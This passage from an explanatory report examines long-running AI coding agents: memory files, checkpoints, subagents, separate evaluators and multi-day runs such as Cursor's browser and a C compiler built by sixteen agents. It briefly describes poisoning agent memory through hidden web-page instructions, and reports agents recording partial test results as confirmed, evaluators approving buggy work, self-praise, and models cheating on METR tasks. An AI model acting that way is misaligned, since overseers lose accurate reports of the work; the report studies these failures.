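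The "Ralph Wiggum" technique, in which a script keeps sending the agent back to work, can be used with or without resets, though people sometimes treat resets as part of it. Prabaker and Wilson compare two versions. In one, the script picks a task from a list and launches a new session for it. In the other, the agent stays in one session with compaction, and a Claude Code plugin intercepts any attempt to stop before the work is complete or the loop reaches a maximum number of rounds. Both versions counter early stopping, but only the first gives the agent a clean context window, and that version depends more on good notes.

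### Notes the agent manages itself

The developers of the two-role harness chose which files the agent would keep and what they would contain. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents a feature that leaves most of those choices to the model. Claude gets a directory and six commands, for viewing, creating, deleting and renaming files and for replacing or inserting text. Claude requests these operations and the developer's software carries them out, so the files stay on the developer's systems and outlast any one conversation.

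In the documentation's example, a user asks for help with a customer's complaint. Claude lists the directory and finds one file of customer service guidelines and another on refunds. It opens the guidelines and then starts on the reply. It loads what the task seems to need and leaves the rest on disk.

A model may not take notes unprompted, so when a developer turns the tool on, Anthropic's servers add an instruction to check the directory before doing anything else and to record progress along the way. The instruction includes the words "ASSUME INTERRUPTION" and a warning that the context window could be reset at any moment. For long jobs, Anthropic recommends combining the tool with compaction, so that the summary keeps the context small and the files hold whatever must not be lost. For software projects, it recommends a progress log and a feature checklist, as in the two-role harness.

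Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, which introduced the tool alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5, includes results from an internal test of agents that search for information. Clearing old tool results from the context improved performance by 29% over the baseline. Clearing them and adding the memory tool improved it by 39%. If both are relative gains, the memory tool added about 8% to what clearing had already achieved:

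$$\frac{1.39}{1.29} \approx 1.08$$

Most of the improvement therefore came from deleting text. The announcement also mentions an 84% reduction in tokens over 100 turns of web search, but that too came from clearing text. Anthropic did not publish the baseline score, the number of tasks or a result for the memory tool alone, so the 8% is a rough guide at best. Notes may well help more on a job that takes many sessions, where a new agent would otherwise start with nothing.

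### Documents in the repository

A team at OpenAI used its whole code repository as the agents' memory. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, reports that three engineers, later seven, spent five months using Codex to build an internal product with about a million lines of code, none of it written by hand. Codex could not access the team's chat threads or shared documents, so decisions made there did not affect its work until someone added them to the repository.

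At first the team wrote everything into one large file, AGENTS.md, which the harness placed in the context at the start. The file crowded out the task and the relevant code, so agents missed important constraints or pursued the wrong ones. It also went out of date quickly, and agents could not tell which rules still applied.

The team then cut the file to about 100 lines and turned it into a map of a larger folder of documents on the design, the product requirements and the plans for current work. For a complex change, the folder holds a plan with a log of progress and decisions, kept in version control with the code. Finished plans stay there too, so an agent can later look up why an earlier agent made a certain choice. The map at least gives an agent a list of what it can look up, which an agent that has to search a stored history doesn't have.

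To keep the documents accurate, the team runs automatic checks that they are current and properly linked, and has an agent regularly look for documents that no longer match the code and propose corrections. When a written rule fails to change what agents do, the team writes a program that rejects any code that breaks it. The error message includes instructions for fixing the problem, so the agent gets them when it needs them, even if it hasn't read the documents.

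The code is also a kind of memory, because agents imitate what they find in it. Lopopolo found that Codex copied existing patterns, including poor ones, which made the code drift. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up until they gave that job to agents. The product has hundreds of users inside OpenAI, which is good evidence that agents can build on each other's work for months. It is weaker evidence that agents stay coherent on their own, because engineers set priorities and repaired the environment throughout. Lopopolo says the team does not know how well the design will remain coherent over years.

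### Saving the work and saving the run

Notes record what an agent knows, but a long job also needs checkpoints, which are saved states the agent can resume from after something goes wrong. Commits serve as checkpoints of the work, so if a change breaks the app, the agent can restore the last version that ran. The commit messages also give the next session a second history to compare with the progress file.

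The developer has to decide how often the agent saves its progress. Osmani gives the example of an agent that processes 200 documents in four hours and hits an error on the next one. Without a checkpoint, it has to start again from the first document. At that pace, saving after every 20 documents would limit the loss to 24 minutes of work. Saving after every document would reduce the loss further, but the agent would spend more of its time saving.

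A commit saves the code but not a record of what the agent was doing. If the harness crashes, the conversation may be lost, including a diagnosis the agent had just reached and not yet written down. Saving the state of the run means storing that history where it will survive a crash.

In the first version of Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, the harness, the history and the agent's files all shared one container (an isolated computing environment), so a container failure destroyed the session. Anthropic then moved the history into a log outside both the harness and the container. The log is append-only, so software can add events but not change old ones. The harness records each event there as the agent works. After a crash, a new harness starts with the session's identifier, fetches the log and resumes from the last event.

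If the container fails instead, the harness reports the failure to the model as a tool error, and the model can retry in a new container. The new container starts from a standard recipe, so edits that existed only in the old one would probably be lost. The agent might be able to redo them from the log, but committing them beforehand is simpler. If the harness crashed after sending a command but before recording the result, the agent might not be able to tell from the log whether the command had taken effect. Repeating it could, for instance, send the same email twice.

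The log also lets an agent recover details lost in compaction. A summary replaces the old text in the context, but the original events remain in the log, and the model can request any stretch of them, such as the events leading up to a particular action. In the run where a summary left out Tom, the right answer, the agent could have used such a log to find him, but it would have needed a reason to look and a rough idea of where, because requests go by position in the log. Anthropic reports that sessions start faster under the new design, but gives no figures on how often agents reread the log or whether doing so improves their work.

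### How notes fail

Agents leave things out of notes, much as they do with summaries. Failed approaches are especially easy to omit because they usually leave no trace in the finished code. Prabaker and Wilson therefore recommend keeping two documents. One is a timestamped log of what the agent tried, which bugs turned up and whether each fix worked. The other is a description of the project and its files, which the agent updates as the project changes.

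An incorrect note can do more harm than a missing one, because a fresh agent has little to check it against. In the case mentioned earlier, Claude Code's summaries recorded partial test results as confirmed, which misled later sessions. Osmani describes a slower version of this problem, which he calls memory drift, where an agent picks up a shortcut from a few unusual cases and then applies it everywhere. The opening test in the two-role harness guards against some of these errors, since an agent that finds the chat window broken will not believe a progress file that lists it as working. No such test exists for notes about a user's wishes or the reasons for a decision.

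Outsiders can also plant false notes. According to *Claude Managed Agents*, an independent guide to the service, agents can by default read and write the memory files that a developer attaches. Hidden instructions on a web page could therefore lead an agent to save a malicious entry, which agents would trust as their own memory in later sessions. The guide recommends making files read-only unless the agent needs to change them.

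Accurate notes help only if the agent reads them. Sometimes the agent misses them for a reason as trivial as the filename. Claude Code looks for a file called CLAUDE.md and, according to the blog KernelTalks, ignores one called AGENTS.md unless someone tells it to look there. Length is a more persistent problem. Anthropic's memory tool shows only part of any file longer than 16,000 characters, and the model has to request the rest. A list of 200 features like Anthropic's sample would be about 70,000 characters long, so reading all of it would take at least five requests.

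An agent may also ignore a rule that is in its context. Purdue University's *Claude Code Quick-Start Guide* advises that if Claude keeps ignoring a rule, the CLAUDE.md file is probably too long. An Anthropic course on CLAUDE.md suggests the usual way of improving the file, which is to add a correction whenever Claude makes the same mistake twice, but each correction lengthens the file and makes the other rules a little easier to miss. The course also advises cutting the file down to what a newcomer would need on the first day.

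Somebody therefore has to prune the notes, and developers increasingly give the job to a model. In May 2026, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and stored memories, looks for recurring mistakes and reorganises the files. But notes avoid the losses of compaction only until they are rewritten. The configuration files that lost safety rules in the compaction test by Zerhoudi and colleagues were notes of this kind. A process designed for notes may do much better than a general compaction prompt, but developers who don't want to rely on that can set dreaming to hold its changes until a person has reviewed them.

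## What do subagents and separate checkers add?

Compaction and notes deal with text that an agent has already read. A harness can also give one part of the task to a subagent, a second model instance that has its own context window and returns a result. This mainly saves space in the main agent's context window, because the subagent does much of the reading. Harnesses also use separate instances as checkers to judge whether the work is correct, which the main agent tends to judge badly.

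### Saving context by delegating

Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)* (January 2026) gives the example of a customer support agent handling a complaint that an order isn't working. The agent needs a few facts about the order, but looking them up adds more than 2,000 tokens of past purchases and shipping details to its context, which stay there while it tries to diagnose the fault. If a subagent does the lookup, the full record goes into the subagent's context, and the main agent receives only the 50 to 100 tokens it needs.

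The savings add up over a long run. The illustrative run in the section on compaction produced 2 million tokens and needed 14 compactions. Suppose that 1.5 million of those tokens come from reading files and search results, and that subagents do this reading and return a twentieth of it. The main agent's history then comes to

$$500{,}000 + \frac{1{,}500{,}000}{20} = 575{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

With the same settings as before, that takes 3 compactions. An early detail with a 0.95 chance of surviving each one has a $0.95^3 \approx 0.86$ chance of lasting the whole run, up from 0.49.

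Delegation usually increases the total number of tokens used. The agents still have to read the same 1.5 million tokens between them, and each one also needs its own copy of the background and has to write up its results for the others. In Anthropic's testing, systems with several agents typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks.

A subagent's report can omit things, just as a compaction summary can, but the subagent is at least given the question its report has to answer. Delegation therefore works best for lookups where the main agent can specify exactly what information it needs, and less well when nobody thought to ask about the important fact. For example, a subagent sent to find the status of an order might see that the customer has already returned the same product twice and leave that out of its report.

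### Anthropic's research system

Claude's Research feature, which answers questions by searching the web and other sources, is a well-known system built on subagents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes how it works. A lead agent plans the research and saves the plan outside its context, because the system truncates any context longer than 200,000 tokens. It then starts subagents, usually three to five at once, to search for different parts of the answer. When they have all reported back, the lead agent either starts more subagents or writes the answer. Once the answer is written, a final agent matches its claims to their sources.

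A system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. One question asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The lead agent divided the question among subagents, which found the answer. The single agent ran its searches one at a time and failed to find it.

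Anthropic also reports that a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. The winning system therefore probably used nearly four times as many tokens as the agent it beat. On BrowseComp, the benchmark of hard-to-find facts, token use explained 80% of the variance in performance. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. A single agent can't use as many because its context window would fill up, so subagents are partly a way to get past that limit.

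The developers also had to write instructions that made the lead agent delegate properly. Early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions. When the lead agent gave a short instruction such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated current supply chains. To prevent this, the developers had the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on sources and clear boundaries.

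### Subagents on an equal budget

If extra tokens explain the gain, it should shrink when both sides get the same budget. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave both sides equal numbers of reasoning tokens on questions that require several linked facts. Single agents did as well or better. Their theoretical argument uses the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. If $A$ is the right answer, $X$ is everything the agents have read, and $M$ is the set of messages they pass on, then

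$$I(A; M) \le I(A; X)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, a message cannot contain more information about the answer than the text it came from, so every handoff either preserves information or loses it.

This argument assumes that the single agent uses its context perfectly, but context rot means that it often doesn't. Tran and Kiela therefore predict that multi-agent systems become competitive when a single agent uses its context poorly. Their questions probably fit easily into one window, so they do not test delegation where it should help most.

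Other comparisons also found little benefit from dividing up the work itself. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with a planner and other roles scored 0.015 higher than a single agent that made the same number of model calls, a difference well within the noise (p = 0.80). When the team could use two to three times as much computation, the two tied. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 configurations on six benchmarks and measured coordination overheads of 58% to 515%. According to *PACE* (2026), the journal version of that study found that the gains from using multiple agents shrink as the single agent gets better, and become losses once the single agent scores above about 45%.

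### The case against subagents

The day before Anthropic published its account, Yan (2025) argued in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* that developers should avoid multi-agent systems. Yan co-founded Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In his main example, an agent has to build a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. It assigns the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first misunderstands and builds something that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that moves nothing like the original, and the main agent has to combine the two.

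Yan argues that sending each subagent the original request is not enough. The main agent may have decided how to divide the task after a long conversation and several tool calls, and any detail of these could affect what a subtask means. His first principle is therefore that agents should share their full histories. But two subagents that share everything up to the moment they start still can't see each other's later work, so the bird and the background might come out in different visual styles. This leads to his second principle, that actions carry implicit decisions. An agent that draws a bird has to choose a style even if nobody mentioned one, and parallel agents make such choices separately.

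The first principle also conflicts with the reason for delegating. If a main agent with a history of 100,000 tokens passes all of it to ten subagents, they have to process a million tokens in total before doing any work, and each starts with whatever context rot the history causes. If the main agent passes on only a short instruction, it saves context but risks another mistake like the Super Mario background. Yan advised using one agent that works through the task in sequence, with a separate model to compress the history when it gets too long, but this loses information in the same way as compaction.

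Information also gets lost when subagents report back to the main agent. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives the example of a security subagent that finds a flaw in how a program handles logins, and the flaw affects another subagent's analysis of the program's architecture. The main agent has to notice the connection and pass the finding on, and critical details often disappear after several such handoffs.

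The two companies disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Yan made one exception, for Claude Code's subagents, which in June 2025 usually only answered questions, without writing code, and never worked at the same time as the main agent. He accepted that using them kept their investigations out of the main agent's history. Anthropic wrote that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating with one another in real time.

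LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems*, a reply to both posts, made the distinction explicit by stating that systems that mainly read are easier to build than systems that mainly write. If two subagents search the web, the main agent can sort out any overlap in their findings, but two that edit the same program may leave it with code that doesn't fit together. Willison (2025), who had been sceptical of multi-agent systems, wrote that Anthropic's account had won him over. Yan had not changed his mind by September, when he discussed the subject in a session written up in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025). The write-up compares splitting a task between agents to a game of telephone. Anthropic's account had already suggested a partial remedy, in which subagents save their output to files and send the main agent only a reference. This avoids retelling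 the results, but the subagents can still make conflicting decisions.

### Cognition's change of position

Ten months after his first post, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that Cognition was using multi-agent systems that worked in practice. In most of them, only one agent writes and the others advise it. He still thought groups of agents writing in parallel saw little real use. He pointed out that impressive demonstrations, such as the web browser Cursor built with large numbers of agents, had a simple test of success, which most real software lacks.

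Cognition has also built a manager Devin that can now split a large job among child Devins and coordinate them. At first the managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they had little context on, and wrote as if the child agents had all the context they did. The child agents didn't pass on messages meant for one another. Cognition worked specifically on each problem, but Yan wrote that all of these areas still needed improvement.

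In 2025, Yan expected agents to learn this kind of communication without separate work, as single agents got better at talking to people. That has happened only partly. He says newer models have a better sense of their own context limits and of what a collaborator needs to know, but he describes the remaining problems as communication problems and expects further training to reduce them. This gives some support to the view that the deficit is temporary, since Yan had argued publicly against multi-agent systems, although his company, Cognition, now sells one.

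### Why a separate checker helps

Cognition's most successful arrangement pairs Devin, which writes code, with Devin Review, which checks it. Devin Review finds an average of two bugs in each proposed set of changes, and about 58% of the bugs are severe. Both agents may well run on the same model, so it isn't obvious why the reviewer catches bugs that Devin missed.

The review works partly because the reviewer starts with an empty context window. Yan found that it worked best when the two agents shared no context beforehand, although he advises agents that divide up a task to share context. After hours of work, the coding agent's window is full of files, failed commands and abandoned ideas. The reviewer reads only the changes and whatever it decides to look up. It also hasn't seen the user's instructions, so it may question an insecure design that the coding agent accepted because the user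 had asked for it. The coding agent then uses its fuller knowledge of the job to decide which findings to act on. Otherwise it could undo what the user wanted.

Anthropic traced another part of the problem to agents' tendency to praise their own work even when it is mediocre. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes Anthropic experiments in which a separate evaluator judged the work. Separation alone did not remove the leniency, because the evaluator was also a language model and inclined to be generous to a language model's output. But Rajasekaran found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work. As a possible reason, Prabaker and Wilson suggest that people can recognise the flaws in a painting or a meal without being able to produce a better one.

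That reason doesn't hold for every task. Anthropic warns that a checker may not catch problems reliably when judging an approach is as hard as coming up with one. It also warns that a checker told only to see whether the work is good, without more specific criteria, will approve whatever it gets.

In Rajasekaran's web design experiments, the evaluator opened each page in a browser, scored it on design quality, originality, craft and functionality, and wrote a critique. The generator (the agent doing the work) then revised the page or started again. For a Dutch art museum's website, the generator had produced a polished but conventional dark page by the ninth round. In the tenth, it discarded that page and built a gallery of three-dimensional rooms that visitors enter through doorways.

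The evaluator may have contributed less to these results than it seems. The generator also had the criteria, and its first attempts, before any feedback, were already noticeably better than pages made without the criteria. Over the 5 to 15 rounds, scores generally rose and then levelled off, and Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one.

### The game-maker experiment

Rajasekaran then applied the method to whole applications, with three agents running on Claude Opus 4.5. The process had five steps:

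1. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a description of the product.
2. The generator took one feature and proposed what it would build in the next stage and how to verify it.
3. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed on the criteria.
4. The generator built the feature and assessed its own work.
5. The evaluator used the running application as a user would, and graded it. If any grade fell below a fixed threshold, the stage failed and the generator received a list of faults to repair.

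In its January post, Anthropic warns against a similar division of labour, in which one agent writes features, another writes tests and a third reviews the code, and each handoff loses context. The agreed criteria were meant to reduce that loss by giving the generator and the evaluator the same written definition of "done".

The test request was for a retro video game maker with a level editor, an editor for sprites (the game's characters and other images), and a mode for playing the result. Rajasekaran gave the same request to a single agent for comparison.

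| | Single agent | Planner, generator and evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Scope | The features in the request | 16 features in ten stages, including sound, animation and an AI level designer |
| Play mode | Characters appeared but did not respond to the controls | The character moved and the game ran, with some faults |

The three-agent version had clear flaws. The character overlapped with a platform it landed on, and a wall too high to jump over blocked the level. But Rajasekaran could play the game, whereas the single agent's version was unplayable.

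This comparison is weak. It used one request, run once in each setup as far as the post reports, and Rajasekaran judged the results himself, knowing which was which. The harness also differed from the single agent in several ways at once, with a plan, agreed criteria, an evaluator and 22 times the money. For $200, the single agent could have made 22 separate attempts or spent several more hours testing and repairing its first one. Prabaker and Wilson themselves present the harness as an expensive experiment, not a sensible default.

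The evaluator's logs are better evidence that the checking itself helped. The generator had assessed its own work at the end of each stage, so every fault the evaluator reported was one the generator had let through. The third stage alone had 27 criteria, all for the level editor. The evaluator found that a tool meant to fill a rectangle with tiles placed them only where the user started and stopped dragging. It also found that the server treated a request to reorder animation frames as a request about a single frame. Prabaker and Wilson say the automated unit tests had not caught this second fault.

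The evaluator became this useful only after several rounds of tuning. Early versions found real bugs, then judged them unimportant and approved the work. They also tested superficially. Rajasekaran read the logs for places where the evaluator's judgement differed from his own, and rewrote its instructions. Even then it missed small layout problems and bugs in features that took several steps to reach.

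Checking was cheap compared with building. In a later experiment, a simpler version of the harness, running on Claude Opus 4.6, built a music production program for $124.70. The evaluator's three passes cost $10.39, about 8% of the total, and the two rounds of repairs that followed its findings cost $42.77, about 34%. After the second round of building, the evaluator found that the record button still only switched on and off without capturing sound from the microphone. But the evaluator couldn't hear, so it was little help with the music, which the people who listened thought was poor.

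### Memory and judgement

Delegated reading helps with memory. If incoherence were only a memory problem, delegation, larger windows and better compaction should together remove most of it.

On the game maker, the single agent treated a plausible-looking program as finished. This doesn't look like a memory problem, because the agent would have found the fault by pressing an arrow key in play mode, without recalling any earlier work. A larger context window would not obviously have helped. The same mistake may cause some of the early stopping that users see on long tasks.

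A fresh reviewer may help with both context rot and poor judgment. To the extent that Devin Review finds bugs because its context window is nearly empty, it is compensating for context rot, and the coding agent might find the same bugs if it could clear its own window. But Rajasekaran's first evaluators also had separate contexts, and they still approved work in which they had just found real bugs. This shows that an agent can judge badly even when the relevant facts are in its context.

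Poor judgement isn't necessarily a fundamental limit of the model. Rajasekaran made the evaluator stricter by changing its instructions, so the underlying model could already recognise many of the faults but had to be told to look for them and insist on repairs. Developers could presumably train a model to do this without a separate evaluator. However, the evaluator's standard came from Rajasekaran, who compared its verdicts with his own over several rounds. That may be impossible when nobody can judge a task's results until months later. Even a well-tuned evaluator also lets some errors through.

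## What do the reported day-long and week-long runs show?

Between September 2025 and July 2026, developers reported on several agent runs that lasted from a day to two weeks. Two reports cover a single agent, and the other three cover large projects with many agents: a web browser, a compiler (a program that turns source code into a form a computer can run), and the translation of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into another programming language.

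| Run | Clock time | Agents | What people supplied | What checked the work | Who outside the project confirmed the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Over 30 hours | Apparently one | Unknown | Unknown | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Unnamed tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | Over 24 hours | One, with repeated compaction | Unknown | Tests, by OpenAI's account | Nobody, as far as is known |
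| Cursor's web browser (January 2026) | About a week | Hundreds, with about 2,000 at the peak | Web standards and reference screenshots | A compiler, screenshots and judge agents | A blogger who built and ran it |
| Carlini's C compiler (February 2026) | Two weeks | 16, in nearly 2,000 sessions | Tests, build scripts and an existing compiler | Tests and comparison with that compiler | A compiler expert who reviewed the code |
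| Sumner's port of Bun (May 2026, described in July) | 11 days | Up to 64 at once, in about 50 workflows | The original program, its tests, a porting guide and constant supervision | A compiler, tests and reviewer agents | Companies and developers who use it |

### The single-agent claims

Anthropic reported in one sentence of *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* that it had seen the model keep its focus for more than 30 hours on complex tasks. Edwards (2025), in *Anthropic says its new AI model “maintained focus” for 30 hours*, pointed out that the company gave no details of those tasks. The press reported a few details. According to Slashdot's *New Claude Model Runs 30-Hour Marathon To Create 11,000-Line Slack Clone*, which relays a report by The Verge, the agent built a workplace chat app and stopped when it had finished. Fortune's *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) adds that the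 agent had minimal oversight and that Anthropic's previous Opus 4 model could work on its own for only seven hours.

Writing 11,000 lines in 30 hours works out to about 370 lines an hour. A model can write that much in a few minutes, so the agent must have spent most of the time on something else. It may have been testing and repairing its work, which would show persistence, or redoing work it had forgotten. Outsiders can't tell which without the code or a record of the run. It is also unclear how much of the increase from seven hours to 30 came from the model, because Anthropic released new tools for memory and context editing on the same day.

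OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) reports that the model worked on tasks for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations, with the help of compaction. It describes the agent repeatedly improving its program, fixing failing tests and eventually succeeding, but it doesn't name the 24-hour tasks or give the number of failed attempts.

OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes a later, better-documented run in which an employee gave GPT-5.3-Codex an empty repository and asked it to build a design tool. The agent worked for about 25 hours without interruption, used about 13 million tokens and wrote about 30,000 lines of code. The employee judged that it had followed the specification, stayed on task and repaired failures as it went. This is fairly good evidence that one agent can stay on task for a day with compaction, but it is a single run, and the person who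 set the task also judged the result. OpenAI made a similar claim in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex*, which describes the model building complex games and apps over several days.

### OpenAI's 24 hours and METR's 2 hours 42 minutes

Around the time GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was released, METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI agents work on their own, estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, so even the upper end was less than a quarter of the run length OpenAI reported.

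METR gave the model 170 tasks, mostly in software, and had an estimate of how long each would take a skilled person. It then fitted a logistic curve to the successes and failures. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve has the form

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where $P(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $k$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR also estimated that the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 30 minutes, which implies that $k$ is about 0.82. For a task that takes a person 20 hours, the formula then gives

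$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (1200/162)^{0.82}} \approx 0.16$$

OpenAI's figure is how long the agent ran, while METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they would take a person, so the two don't conflict. The agent could spend 24 hours on a job that would take a person three hours.

METR also measured how often the model succeeds, whereas OpenAI reported seeing some long runs succeed. On the curve above, a developer who tried ten 20-hour tasks would expect one or two to succeed and could truthfully report those successes. This is a rough extrapolation, since METR had very few tasks that long.

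METR tried two such tasks and scored them by hand. One was a program that tells people when and where to stargaze, and the other was a text adventure game. METR estimated that each would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an earlier version of it made five attempts at each task between them. All ten failed, although one attempt at the stargazing program made notable progress. If each attempt had an independent 16% chance of success, ten failures in a row would happen about 17% of the time. The failures are therefore compatible with the curve, but they suggest that it may overestimate success on long tasks.

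METR tested whether its own harness had held the model back by also trying OpenAI's Codex harness and a simple harness with automatic compaction. Both seemed to do worse than METR's, and the estimated time horizon with Codex was under an hour. METR couldn't run the harnesses on exactly the same tasks, and it suspects that Codex suits a different way of working, but it found no sign that compaction would have raised the score.

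Letting agents run longer didn't help much either. METR allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget until then, but the agents' chance of success on these tasks rose only modestly beyond 5 million.

METR's estimate depends on scoring choices. Leaving out seven tasks with apparent faults raises it to 3 hours 28 minutes. Counting an attempt as a success even when the model cheated raises it to about 3 hours 50 minutes, and doing both raises it to 5 hours 15 minutes. OpenAI had the right to approve the report before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

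### Cursor's agents and the browser

Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, tried to get hundreds of agents to work on one project. In the first design, all the agents had equal status. They claimed tasks in a shared file, and a lock allowed only one agent to change the file at a time. Some agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, while others changed the file without it. Twenty agents achieved about as much as two or three would have.

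Cursor then replaced the lock with a simpler rule that rejected an agent's change if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents began to avoid difficult tasks. They made small, safe changes for long periods without making progress, and none took responsibility for making the whole program work.

The design that worked gave agents different roles:

- Planners explore the code and create tasks. They can start further planners for particular areas.
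- Workers each complete the task they receive, without coordinating with other workers.
- A judge decides at the end of each cycle whether to continue, and the next cycle starts fresh.

Cursor also tried an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts between workers, but removed it because it caused more delays than it solved.

Better memory probably would not have stopped the first agents from choosing easy work. The new harness prevented this by assigning each worker one task that it couldn't swap for an easier one. The system then kept working on hard problems, but that is weak evidence about whether any of its agents would have done so alone.

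To test the system, Cursor had it build a web browser. The agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Wilson Lin said in an interview that about 2,000 agents were working at the peak, and that people could stop a run after it started but could not steer it (Willison 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*). Of the three large projects, the browser is therefore the clearest test of agents working without human help.

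Lin had arranged a lot of help for the agents beforehand. The repository contained the official web standards, which set out in detail how a browser should behave. The agents could compare screenshots of their pages with reference images. They also wrote in Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects many kinds of mistake, so an agent could find some errors without running the program.

Cursor's announcement did not include instructions for building the browser. Two days later, a developer who writes as embedding-shapes tried to build it and got 34 errors. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, embedding-shapes (2026) reported that none of the latest 100 versions they checked compiled cleanly. Lin later told Willison that the harness tolerated small errors on purpose, because requiring every change to compile would have kept thousands of agents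 waiting for one another. He said that the agents soon fixed such errors and that the number of errors stayed stable. By his estimate, the agents made thousands of changes an hour at the peak, so 100 versions could cover as little as a few minutes. But embedding-shapes was right that Cursor had not given readers a working version they could use to check its claims.

Cursor then added instructions, which Willison used to build the browser on 19 January (Willison, 2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*). Pages were legible and looked mostly correct, but Google's home page had unstyled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. Jonas Nelle, an engineer at Cursor, told Goldman that he wouldn't replace Chrome with the browser (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

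JavaScript did not work because the agents had switched it off while they were still building that part of the browser. They had also used existing libraries for some parts that a browser built from scratch would be expected to include, such as page layout. Lin blamed his own instructions, which had never specified what the agents should write themselves. Their use of libraries could be drift from the goal or a reasonable response to an incomplete specification.

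Annoyed by the publicity around Cursor's browser, embedding-shapes built their own by steering a single Codex agent for three days. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, found it really impressive. It had 20,000 lines of Rust, compared with about 1.6 million in Cursor's, and used no outside Rust libraries. The two browsers may not have the same features, and a person guided the single agent throughout. But the comparison shows that neither the number of agents nor the number of lines is a good measure of what a run achieved.

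In Cursor's longest reported run, agents spent more than three weeks moving the company's own editor from one interface framework to another, adding 266,000 lines of code and removing 193,000. The result passed Cursor's automatic tests but still needed careful review. Lin admits that the system needs periodic fresh starts to prevent drift and tunnel vision, so individual agents evidently still lose track of their task.

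### A C compiler from sixteen agents

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes using a much simpler harness, a version of the "Ralph Wiggum" loop. It started each session of Claude Opus 4.6 in a fresh container and had the agent choose its own task. Sixteen of these loops ran at once on a shared repository. The agents had no manager and no way to message one another. An agent claimed a task by adding a small file named after the task, and Git stopped any other agent from claiming the same one.

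This design looks much like Cursor's first one, which failed. It may have worked here because, for most of the project, the agents had hundreds of separate failing tests, so each could pick a different one and tell when it had finished. Each task also had its own lock, so agents did not have to queue for a single file.

The method stopped working when the agents began compiling the Linux kernel, which was effectively one enormous task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no better than one.

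Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the selected files. If it failed, the test could move some of those files back to GCC to narrow the search. Different agents could then fix bugs in different files.

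Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He kept test output short to save context. Left alone, Claude would spend hours running tests, so he added an option that ran only 1% or 10% of them. When new features kept breaking old ones late in the project, he added stricter automatic checks. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) rightly qualifies its claim of autonomy, because although the agents wrote the compiler, a person kept watching for failures and changing the tests to deal with them.

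The finished compiler has 100,000 lines and cost just under $20,000. It can build a working version of Linux for three types of processor, as well as several large programs, and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Carlini also reported serious limits:

- It relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, because its own output for that stage was over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32.
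- Its assembler and linker, the tools that produce the final program, were still buggy, so Carlini's demonstration used GCC's.
- The programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's do with all of GCC's optimisations turned off.
- It can't compile every project, and its code is well below the standard of an expert Rust programmer.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems and mostly failed, since new features and repairs frequently broke something that had worked. This could be incoherence, because each session had only a small part of a large program in its context and may have lacked information about the decisions behind the rest. It could also be a limit of skill, since people also find it hard to change large programs safely. The published results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

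Chris Lattner, who created several widely used compilers and programming languages, reviewed the code. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that he was generally impressed and took the project as evidence that AI automates implementation, which makes human design and judgement more important.

### Porting Bun in eleven days

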